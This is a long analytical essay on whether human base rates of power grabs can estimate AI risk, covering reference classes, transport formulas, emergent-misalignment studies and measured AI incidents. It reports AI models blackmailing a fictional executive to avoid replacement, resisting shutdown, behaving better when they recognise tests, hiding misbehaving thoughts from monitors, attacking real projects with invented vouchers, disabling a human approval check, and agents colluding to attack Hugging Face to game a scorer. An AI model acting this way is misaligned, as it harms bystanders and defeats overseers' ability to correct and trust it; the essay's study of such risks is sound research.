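In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the risk from AI. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read background material, questioned each other's arguments and looked for the reasons they disagreed. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1 percent. By the end, the figures were 20 percent and 0.12 percent.

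The participants also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would narrow the gap between their views. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

The institute's 2024 report on the study traced much of the disagreement to long-term expectations and basic assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to expect slow change and wanted strong evidence before believing in an unprecedented disaster. The worried participants tended to start from what might happen if people created something more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the study, note that many of the differences in worldview went beyond AI.

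The two groups seem to have started from different reference classes. Someone who starts with feared disasters that never happened needs a lot of evidence to reach 20 percent, and someone who starts with gorillas needs a lot to get down to 0.1 percent. So both groups could read the same arguments for two months and barely change their estimates. With only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed, the study can't show how common either view is.

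### Averaging the classes

A person who can't choose between the classes might take an average. This has a respectable justification. If exactly one class has the right rate for AI, and *w* is our credence that a particular class is the right one, the probability we want is

*w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + … ,

where each *r* is the rate in one class and the weights add up to 1.

Giving equal weight to a class with a rate of 1 in a billion and a class with a rate of 90 percent produces an average of about 45 percent. The average would still be about 45 percent if the lower rate were 1 in a million. More precise estimates of the lower rate would therefore barely change the average, which depends almost entirely on the higher rate and the weight given to it.

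Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives very low rates more influence. The odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For two classes, we multiply their odds and take the square root. The odds here are about 1 in a billion and 9 to 1, so the result is about 1 in 10,000. If the lower rate were 1 in a million, the result would be about 1 in 330.

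Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years depends heavily on how he averages the rates. The arithmetic mean is about 3.8 percent, while the geometric mean is about 0.03 percent, more than a hundred times lower. Because a single rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, he replaced the zeros with the lowest rate above zero.

The answer also depends on how we divide the classes. With six equally weighted classes, one at 90 percent and five near zero, the average is 15 percent. If we split the inventions into seven classes, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, there are twelve classes and the average falls to 7.5 percent, although we have learned nothing new. Freitas-Groff tries to prevent this by giving less weight to classes that largely repeat each other, but he has to judge how much they overlap.

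He also replies to critics who call the exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He says that even if the average is unreliable, the calculation shows which classes a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his own figures, the risk of extinction rises as more weight is given to what humans did to other animals.

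## Conditions for applying a human rate to AI systems

Averaging the rates from several reference classes doesn't show whether any of those rates applies to AI systems. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a drug in one city and want to know how well it will work in another.

### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results researchers want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the average result from Los Angeles will be wrong for New York. The researchers can correct for this by weighting the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

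The same method gives a formula for carrying a rate of power grabs from humans to AI systems:

P\*(*y*) = Σ P(*y* | *z*) × P\*(*z*).

Here *y* is an attempted power grab and *z* is a set of circumstances, such as how much power an agent has and how closely others watch it. P(*y* | *z*) is the rate of attempts among humans in those circumstances, and P\*(*z*) is the share of AI systems in them. The Σ means that we add up the results for every set of circumstances. (Pearl and Bareinboim's own formula concerns the effect of a treatment, but they note that the method can also help with purely statistical findings.)

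To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of powerful people under close oversight attempt a power grab, compared with 50 percent of those under weak oversight. If 80 percent of powerful people are under close oversight, the human rate is 18 percent. If only 30 percent of AI systems with similar power are under close oversight, applying the same two rates gives 38 percent for AI. We can calculate this without having observed any AI system attempt a power grab.

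The averaging is valid because the rate in any population is the weighted average of the rates in its subgroups. Error can enter when the human rate is used in place of the unknown AI rate for each set of circumstances. The formula can account for AI systems having more power or less oversight than humans, but using it means assuming that an AI system with a president's powers and oversight would attempt a power grab exactly as often as a president would. People who expect AI systems to be much safer or much more dangerous than humans usually reject this assumption.

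Pearl and Bareinboim draw such assumptions as diagrams, with an extra arrow pointing to anything that may work differently in the two populations. An arrow to age means Los Angeles and New York may have different age distributions, which reweighting by age corrects for. An arrow to the outcome means people of the same age may respond differently in each city, so reweighting isn't enough. If arrows point to everything, nothing learned in Los Angeles applies to New York. The data may not show where the arrows belong, since two diagrams can fit the same data but require different formulas for transferring the result.

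Reweighting can also go wrong if we match people on a proxy for the trait that matters. In another version of the example, the researchers know people's language skill but not their age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same skill will typically differ in age, and the treatment may affect them differently. Job titles could mislead us about AI systems in the same way. A woman who runs a power company has probably spent decades earning her colleagues' trust, and her family lives in a city that needs the electricity. An AI system could get the same job on its first day, without that history or a family in the city.

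The formula also requires human data for every situation AI systems will be in. No human has ever commanded a million copies of himself, and at most one, Harry Truman, has had anything like a chance to dominate the world. Even if AI systems behaved exactly like people, we would have almost no human data for estimating their rate of catastrophic power-seeking in those situations.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing reasons why a result might not carry over is easier than stating the conditions under which it would. Writers on AI have the same habit when they object to one human rate and rely on another.

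### How much one kind of agent can tell us

AI systems may behave differently from humans in the same circumstances, by an unknown amount. We can measure this difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so that adding it to the log-odds of the human rate never produces a rate below zero or above 100 percent. A rate of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, and lower rates have negative log-odds.

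Let the human rate given means be 27 percent, which is close to the share of presidents who try to outstay their terms. The odds are 27 to 73, so the log-odds are about −1. Let the log-odds for AI systems be −1 + *d*, where *d* follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *s*. There is then a 95 percent chance that the log-odds for AI lie between

−1 − 1.96*s* and −1 + 1.96*s*.

To turn log-odds *L* back into a rate, we calculate 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)).

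| *s* | 95% range for the AI rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% exactly |
| 0.5 | 12% to 50% |
| 1 | 5% to 72% |
| 3 | 0.1% to 99% |

If *s* is 0.5, the human rate is a rough but useful guide. If *s* is 3, it tells us almost nothing.

More data on presidents wouldn't help much. The 234 term expiry dates that Versteeg and colleagues studied leave an uncertainty of about 0.15 in the log-odds of the human rate, and removing it would leave the range for *s* = 3 at 0.1 to 99 percent. To estimate *s*, we would need to know how much kinds of agent differ, and humans give us only one observation. The usual formula for a standard deviation can't give an estimate from one observation, because it divides by the number of observations minus one.

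The range is also wide when the starting rate is lower. About 1 in 220 national leaders killed a million civilians. With *s* = 3, the range for AI systems in a similar position runs from 1 in 80,000 to 62 percent.

Anyone who applies a human rate to AI is therefore choosing a value of *s*, knowingly or not. Someone who says that the human rate applies "roughly" may have something like 0.5 in mind, and someone who thinks of AI systems as aliens may have 3 or more in mind. Centring *d* on zero also assumes that AI systems are as likely to fall below the human rate as above it. Known differences between AI systems and humans might justify moving the centre.

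### Which way the differences push

**Superior capability** mostly raises the rate, because an agent that is better at strategy, hacking or persuasion is more likely to succeed. 80,000 Hours notes that AI systems can absorb far more information than any person and work long hours without tiring. But capability also improves the alternatives to seizing power. A system that needs electricity could take over the grid, or it could design a cheaper power station and pay someone to build it. If capability makes both options easier, it doesn't determine which one the system would choose.

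**Copying and coordination** also raise the rate. A general who seeks power has to recruit allies, but an AI system that can run copies of itself may start with allies that share its goals. 80,000 Hours imagines companies running hundreds of millions of copies of a system that had concealed its real goals.

Copying also changes what a rate means. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would attempt a power grab. Among 1,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one would try is 63 percent. If the 1,000 are copies that all behave alike, the chance is only 0.1 percent, but then all of them would try together. Real copies receive different instructions and information, so their behavior would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

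**Less need for human partners** also raises the rate. An AI system that could run its own factories and power stations would have less to lose than a human ruler by turning on people. But even a very capable system depends on people as long as they make the chips and supply the electricity.

**Closer monitoring** lowers the rate. Developers can often read the text in which an AI system works through a problem before acting, whereas no president can read his generals' thoughts. Developers can also plant fake passwords and see whether the system uses them. These methods fail if the system learns to evade them. 80,000 Hours reports that when OpenAI researchers trained models not to think about misbehaving, the models could learn to hide such thoughts and still misbehave.

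Capability, copying, independence and monitoring mainly change an agent's circumstances. The transport formula could adjust for them if humans had ever been in similar circumstances. But some differences change what an agent would do in the same circumstances, and the formula can't adjust for those.

If LeCun and Zador are right that evolution gave humans a dominance drive, the lack of one in AI systems lowers the rate. AI systems also lack evolved kinship, which raises the rate because they have no inherited attachment to the people they might harm. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more. Among humans, kinship can restrain power-seeking but can also motivate it, since some rulers hold on to power so that their children can inherit it.

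Developers who want AI systems to care about people as humans do would need a way to produce that concern. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes human social and moral drives as a possible starting point for a hypothetical brain-like AI. It describes finding code that would lead to good social motives as an unsolved problem.

**Training towards human approval** lowers the rate if it gives AI systems the goals people want them to have. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of the case for worry whom 80,000 Hours quotes, argue that training should tend to remove secret murder plots, because plotting uses computing power and doesn't help a system perform the tasks people train it on. They still put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1 percent. 80,000 Hours isn't sure how strong this training pressure is. A system with different goals could also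 win approval by behaving well whenever people might be watching, and training would then reduce bad behaviour in tests more than elsewhere.

### Testing the reply about peaceful humans

80,000 Hours uses several of these differences to explain why capable humans are mostly peaceful and AI systems might not be. In its view, a bid for huge amounts of power usually isn't worth the effort for people, who face others about as able as themselves and gain a lot from cooperating. AI systems might greatly outmatch humans and might not need them for anything. They might also be more inclined towards conflict because they lack evolved instincts for kinship and collaboration.

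If the part about circumstances is right, human history should show that people treat others worse when they are much stronger than those others and don't need them. This fits presidents, who try to outstay their terms more often where courts and rivals are weak. It also fits the colonisation of Tasmania, where British settlers arrived in 1803 with guns and wanted land more than trade. Within about thirty years, violence and disease had killed most of the island's several thousand Aboriginal people.

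But a huge advantage doesn't always lead to conquest. Switzerland could easily occupy Liechtenstein, which has no army, but it would gain little and would alarm its other neighbours, some of which are much stronger than it is. A large advantage over one party seems most dangerous when nobody else can punish its use. So the reply is strongest for an AI system, or a group of systems acting together, that no one can restrain, and weaker for a system that is cleverer than any human but surrounded by rivals.

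Parents have almost total power over a newborn baby, which can't fight back or do anything useful for them, yet most look after it devotedly. Evolved attachment explains much of this. That supports the claim about kinship, because it suggests that an agent with such instincts is safer to trust with complete power over someone than an agent without them.

The claim about instincts covers only collaboration, but evolution also gave humans instincts for domination. AI systems that lack human instincts for collaboration should also lack those for domination.

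Peaceful behavior by humans is weak evidence that an AI system with overwhelming power would be peaceful, but it is not evidence that the system would be dangerous. 80,000 Hours says only that power "might become highly appealing" to such systems.

80,000 Hours also gives two accounts of how AI systems get their goals, and they are hard to reconcile. In its reply, it says AI systems develop goals in a way completely unlike humans. Elsewhere it suggests they might end up with human-like goals, such as valuing knowledge and play, because people train them on human data. If the second account is accurate, human rates might be more relevant than the reply implies.

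### Characters learned from human text

AI assistants run on large language models, programs that first learn to predict the next words in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that models learn to simulate people during this stage, called pre-training. In one of their example stories, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the same job, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent David's ambition in some way.

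Developers then post-train the model by rewarding the responses they prefer. According to Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, this mostly selects and refines a character the model could already portray, which they call the Assistant. If this is right, the user is dealing with something like a person in a story, and *s* might be fairly small, because an assistant in a president's position might do roughly what a human would do.

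Some of the evidence comes from odd behaviour that developers had no reason to encourage. When someone asked Anthropic's Claude why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another version of Claude, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Other evidence comes from patterns of activity inside the models. These patterns represent traits such as secrecy when a model reads about people, and strengthening them makes the Assistant show the same traits.

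The characters in human text aren't a representative sample of humans. Many books describe the nine rulers on Rummel's list, while most of the 10 billion people alive in the same period left almost no written record. Novelists also invent villains for their plots. A model that learned from text how people behave may therefore have learned a rate of power-seeking far above the real one. Post-training pushes that rate down by selecting a helpful character.

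Some of the characters in the training text aren't human. When researchers had Claude Opus 4 complete a thought about its secret goal, it said the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that post-training had created such a goal. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pre-training text made the assistant more malign, and adding descriptions of good behaviour made it less so.

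AI assistants sometimes do things that no human would. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make some models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting a story's author drunk, so that the author still tries to portray the character but does it badly. The comparison may make these failures consistent with their theory, but it doesn't justify applying a human base rate to AI systems. Nonsense strings don't lead humans to attempt coups, so a human rate leaves out any seizures of power that such a bug might cause in an AI system.

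Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their theory explains. At one extreme, only the characters that the language model portrays have goals. At the other, the model itself has alien goals and plays the Assistant only while that serves them. They didn't notice the theory becoming less useful in 2025, when companies greatly increased post-training, but they think this could happen in future. If the theory holds, they expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment. We can't infer from these predicted causes how often AI systems would seize power.

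In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith sees evidence both for and against AI motivations being human-like. Pre-training teaches models what honesty and helpfulness mean before developers try to instil them. Evolution could not instil the pursuit of reproductive fitness in this way, because our ancestors had no concept of it. AI systems that have sought power in tests have mostly done so for reasons people can recognise, such as completing a task. But some of the reasoning they produce gives Carlsmith the impression of a "strange, alien mind", and he finds it plausible that their motives would look quite alien if we really understood them.

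AI systems with alien motives may still behave as humans would. Carlsmith compares them to programs that classify images differently from humans but reliably enough to be useful. The value of *s* depends on whether AI systems act as humans would, whatever goes on inside them. Carlsmith also thinks people who learn from cases of bad AI behaviour should learn just as much from good behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

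### When narrow training changes the whole character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models, which means they gave them some extra training, on a small set of examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 percent of answers to 48 questions registered in advance.

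When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. This makes sense if the model is learning what sort of character to portray. Someone who secretly puts flaws into a customer's code is probably malicious, while someone who writes flawed code for a class is probably a teacher. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and for playing a bully in a school play.

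Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reproduced the effect in four models whose internals anyone can inspect. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and trained comparison versions on good advice about the same subjects. Then they asked every version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another model grade the answers. The versions trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 percent of the time, compared with less than half a percent for the versions trained on good advice.

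The researchers also looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that stand for recognisable ideas, and amplified them one at a time in well-behaved models. About a fifth of the features they had flagged as suspicious caused misalignment. The strongest raised the rate of misalignment to 62 percent, while randomly chosen features almost never had any effect. Most of the features that caused misalignment involved the pursuit of power and control. One produced a declaration about "one world, one people, all worshipping me". When the researchers searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

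*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also supports the idea that the bad character exists before the bad training. It identifies a small set of internal directions shared by four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions from the model's activity during fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

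But when Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the web pages about villains, the models did not reliably become misaligned. They did become reliably misaligned when trained on questions and answers that another AI model had written from the same pages. The form of the text or its machine-written style must therefore matter as well as its content.

Other researchers dispute how much the characters explain. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad training pushes a model towards darker characters and also collapses its representation of characters. If so, a misaligned model is partly a broken imitation of a person. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a proposal by Soligo and colleagues that models learn to misbehave in general because this is easier to learn in training than misbehaving in one area. That explanation may have little to do with human psychology.

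*Knowingly Wrong* also describes an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues that creates a problem for the transport formula. Several remedies, such as mixing harmless examples into the training, hid the misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared when a prompt resembled the original training material. The circumstances relevant to an AI system's behavior may therefore include the style of a question, which political scientists studying humans would not think to record alongside factors like power and oversight.

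All these results concern answers to questions, and saying that AI should rule the world is much easier than trying to rule it. Still, they give a rough idea of how much two AI systems can differ in the same circumstances. In one of Vetter and colleagues' comparisons, the version of a model trained on good medical advice gave 1 misaligned answer in 240, and the version trained on bad advice gave 55 in 240, a difference of more than 4 in log-odds. This isn't typical, because the researchers were trying to produce a large difference. But if a few thousand examples can separate two versions of one model by this much, it is hard to be confident that *s* is only 0.5 for AI systems and humans.

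### Lower bound, upper bound or neither

A human rate would be a lower bound for AI systems if no difference between humans and AI systems lowered the rate, and an upper bound if no difference raised it. Some differences raise the rate and others lower it, so in general a human rate is neither.

The rate for AI systems can change greatly with the sizes of these effects, even when their directions stay the same. In an example with invented numbers, the human rate is again 27 percent, or log-odds of −1. If greater capability and copying add 2 to the log-odds, and training and monitoring subtract 3, the total is −2, or a rate of 12 percent. If capability and copying instead add 3, and training and monitoring subtract 1, the total is 1, or 73 percent.

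With stronger assumptions, we can use a human rate to bound the rate for AI systems. Pearl and Bareinboim note that results carry over more easily if we assume that some influences always act in the same direction. Suppose that more power and weaker oversight never make an agent less likely to attempt a power grab. Then a human rate is a lower bound for an AI system that has at least as much power as the humans, no closer oversight, and at least as strong an inclination to seize power in the same circumstances. If all three conditions are reversed, the human rate is an upper bound.

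An assistant that answers questions about phone bills has far less power than a president, and its developers can read everything it writes. If training has also made it no more inclined to seize power than a president would be in its place, it will attempt a power grab less often than presidents do, so the presidents' rate of 27 percent is a safe but not very useful upper bound. A system that ran an army and that nobody could overrule would meet the power and oversight conditions for a lower bound. But the presidents' rate would be a lower bound only if the system was also at least as inclined as a president to seize power, and we can't learn that from records about presidents.

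## Rates measured on AI systems themselves

Researchers can put an AI model in the same situation a hundred times and count what it does, which historians can't do with human leaders. Since 2025 they have recorded simulated blackmail, attempts to deceive strangers, and a mass break-in at a real company. If these counts showed how AI systems behave when they can gain power, nobody would need to estimate a rate for AI from the behavior of presidents or dictators.

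### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models handled email for a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model threatened to expose him. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die.

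Some newer models misbehave much less often. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios, with five sets of instructions that ranged from safety rules to permission to do almost anything. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 misbehaved 0 to 1 percent of the time under every set, even when the instructions said no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 still reached 100 percent in the murder scenario.

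Human rates change more slowly than rates measured on AI systems. Presidents have tried to outstay their terms about a quarter of the time, whether researchers start counting in 1875 or in 2000. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a rate measured on last year's models may describe systems that hardly anyone still uses.

The rate for a single model also depends on its instructions. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* added three lines to the prompts of five small models, saying that all strategies were acceptable. Ministral 8B's blackmail rate rose from 18 to 68 percent, a change of 2.3 in log-odds, and Gemma 3 12B's rose from 28 to 61 percent. Phi-4's rose only from 0 to 1 percent, and the other two stayed at zero. To predict how often Ministral would blackmail people in real offices, we would need to know how many companies write instructions like these and how often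 the model would find information it could use for blackmail.

### Tests designed to provoke

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares such experiments with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. It describes how Herb Terrace at first believed that his chimp Nim could form sentences, the longest of which was 16 signs begging for an orange. After hours of studying recordings, he realised that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs.

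Summerfield and colleagues think researchers may be prompting AI models in a similar way. The blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. In other experiments, researchers gave a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. When the model kept working, they reported that it had resisted shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then telling it that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, its failure to shut down is weak evidence that it is trying to survive.

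A provoked test can show that a model is capable of blackmail and which conditions make blackmail more likely, but not how often it occurs outside the test. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI systems might scheme against people. They want researchers to compare the provoking condition with a suitable control and to measure how common the behaviour is across many situations.

### When a model recognises the test

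A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the full account of the blackmail experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. (A model's statement may not reveal what actually drives its behaviour, so this is suggestive rather than conclusive.)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the scenarios it takes to be real and 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 10 percent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of about 18 percent. If a later version recognises 95 percent of tests, they will measure about 2 percent, although the model still misbehaves in 20 percent of the scenarios it takes to be real.

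The 0 to 1 percent rates of the newest models could therefore come from better training, better recognition of tests, or both. The blackmail scenario is now well known, and developers have had good reason to train against it. New scenarios that look like ordinary work would help distinguish these explanations.

Recognizing that a scene is artificial could also raise the measured rate. A model that takes the scene for fiction may play the villain because such stories usually go that way. The test would then be a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary office work, but the model could still be unsafe, because it might also mistake real work for fiction.

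### Hacking tests that reached real people

In July 2026 AISI compared two simulated computer networks by asking AI agents to break into them and find a protected piece of data. It was not trying to provoke misconduct. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that seven models made 122 attempts in total. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally stop these models from helping with dangerous hacking.

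In 10 of the 122 runs, or 8 percent, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human volunteer who maintained the project rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The 8 percent is an average over models with very different rates. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had incidents in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol had one in 35 runs, or 3 percent. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined. Treating the Mythos 5 runs as independent gives a plausible range of 11 to 35 percent for its true rate in this test, but they weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

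Faults in the test explain some of the behaviour. In some runs, the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going outside the permitted area. OpenAI points out that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't explain how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

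### Misconduct in ordinary tasks

AISI has also tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. This time the maintainers it targeted were simulated.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* nevertheless describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI had simulated tasks of the kind its own staff give to its coding agent. Socket reports that this simulation produced 34 serious warnings about Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

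By that count Astra behaved about twice as well as Sol, yet it also attempted attacks in AISI's test. Both results can be right because most coding tasks give an agent little reason to attack anyone, so a model can behave well in nearly all of them and still attack when the situation gives it a reason. A company that uses Astra to fix billing software can learn more from OpenAI's simulation than one that uses it to test network security.

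Researchers comparing models can also mistake skill for a tendency to attack. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 40 percent of runs, but one succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts and the other in 25 percent. A researcher who counts only completed attacks will report rates of 36 percent and 10 percent, although the models are equally inclined to attack.

A low rate per task can still produce many incidents. If Astra did a million tasks a day like those in OpenAI's simulation, and the rate stayed the same, it would cause about 630 serious warnings a day.

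### Seven hundred agents attack a website

The largest count comes from an accident. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began giving hacking exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the exercises are impossible to solve by the permitted method. Some agents looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave each other messages, and started a message board. Three days later, hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

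Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. As with human rulers, the rate depends on the denominator:

| Which agents we count | How many | Share that joined the attack |
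|---|---|---|
| All agents in the exercises | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began | 533 | Over 90% |

The 58 and 90 percent figures describe agents in unusual circumstances. The agents that found the board usually had an impossible exercise. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They also joined while other agents were already attacking. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

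The 3.5 percent has the opposite problem, because most of the other agents never found the board and we don't know whether they would have joined. They resemble the officers in coup data who never had a chance to act.

### Why 1,200 agents are not 1,200 trials

Pollsters can estimate a percentage to within about three points by interviewing 1,200 randomly chosen people. Copies of one AI model on a shared message board provide much less information, because whatever leads one to join an attack will probably lead the others to join too.

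Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. If *p* is the true rate, the typical squared error of an estimate from *n* independent observations is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair of observations has correlation *r*, the squared error is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large. The effective sample size is therefore

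*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

For the 1,200 agents on the board, it falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation *r* | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

With an effective sample of 10, the margin of error around 58 percent is about 31 points instead of 3. Adding agents barely narrows it, because at a correlation of 0.1 even a million agents would provide no more information than 10 independent ones.

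Nobody knows the correlation among the Hugging Face attackers, and one incident isn't enough to estimate it. We would need several separate groups of agents to find message boards, so we could compare how many joined an attack in each group. If nearly all the agents joined in some groups and almost none in others, the correlation would be high.

The right sample size also depends on the question. Anthropic's 100 blackmail runs had no shared message board, so they give a fairly precise rate for Claude Opus 4 in that scenario. They are much weaker evidence about AI models in general, just as asking one person the same question 100 times is weak evidence about public opinion. In an estimate for AI models in general, Claude Opus 4 is a single observation. Even models from different companies aren't fully independent, since their developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

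### Test scores, assigned tasks and power

The Hugging Face attackers gained control of computers that other people depended on, which fits the definition of power-seeking, but most seem to have done so for a test score.

METR looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the program that would score their exercises, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials. Only 21 mentioned helping or empowering other agents. An AI model classified the reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully.

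The agents had already worked out the answers to their exercises, but they attacked Hugging Face partly because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

An agent can gain power while pursuing some other goal. A student who breaks into the school office to find out how an exam will be marked may not want to run the school, but he still gets the keys. Stuart Russell's coffee robot illustrated the same worry. One of the main coordinators on the message board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between the site and the coordinator's exercise. That would make sense if the coordinator wanted access only as a means, though its run may also have just ended.

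Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a personal score. They built tools that were useful mainly to other agents, and some ruined their own chances by volunteering for risky experiments. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had rewarded collaboration in certain cases, which might explain this behaviour. The copies' tendency to treat each other's goals as their own might also explain it. The investigation didn't determine the cause.

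AISI concluded that the agents in its July test acted to complete their assigned task. They did not try to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term fits an agent that grants a wish by means the wisher would never have chosen.

The blackmail in Anthropic's tests is closer to power-seeking in the ordinary sense, since the model tried to control a person to keep its position. The behavior described in one of the warnings about Astra also comes fairly close. The model scheduled an automatic job after giving it every available permission and turning off the approval requirement, which removed a human check on what the job could do.

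None of these cases shows an AI system trying to rule anyone for the long term. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a May 2026 METR report found that the agents AI companies used internally appeared to lack the motivation to try this. The Hugging Face attack happened after that assessment, but the motives recorded there don't contradict it. The attack does show that agents can seize other people's resources without that motivation.

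### People in the same tests

Nobody seems to have tested people in these scenarios. If 80 out of 100 office workers playing the threatened assistant also chose blackmail, an AI rate of 80 percent would mainly reflect the scenario, whereas if only five did, it would reflect more about the models. The control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues recommend wouldn't answer this, because they compare a model's behaviour in two situations, not models with people.

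Researchers can run matched experiments on people and AI systems. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave people and language models three tasks with the same underlying structure. People saw the information on a graphical display and models received it as text, but both had to judge how risky a situation was and then decide what to do. The blackmail scenario could be adapted in much the same way.

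A human version would also have weaknesses. Like AI models that recognize a test, volunteers would know that the executive was imaginary and that they had little to lose. A fair comparison with AISI's hacking test would be even harder, because professional security testers know they could go to prison for attacking strangers, while an AI agent faces no such punishment. If fewer professionals misbehaved, we wouldn't know whether their motives or the law explained the difference.

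Over 90 percent of a group of AI agents joined an attack, but without a human comparison, that rate doesn't show that they were less restrained than people would have been. People also follow their peers into acts they know are wrong, as most of the policemen at Józefów did when they could have been excused.

### Systems with far greater means

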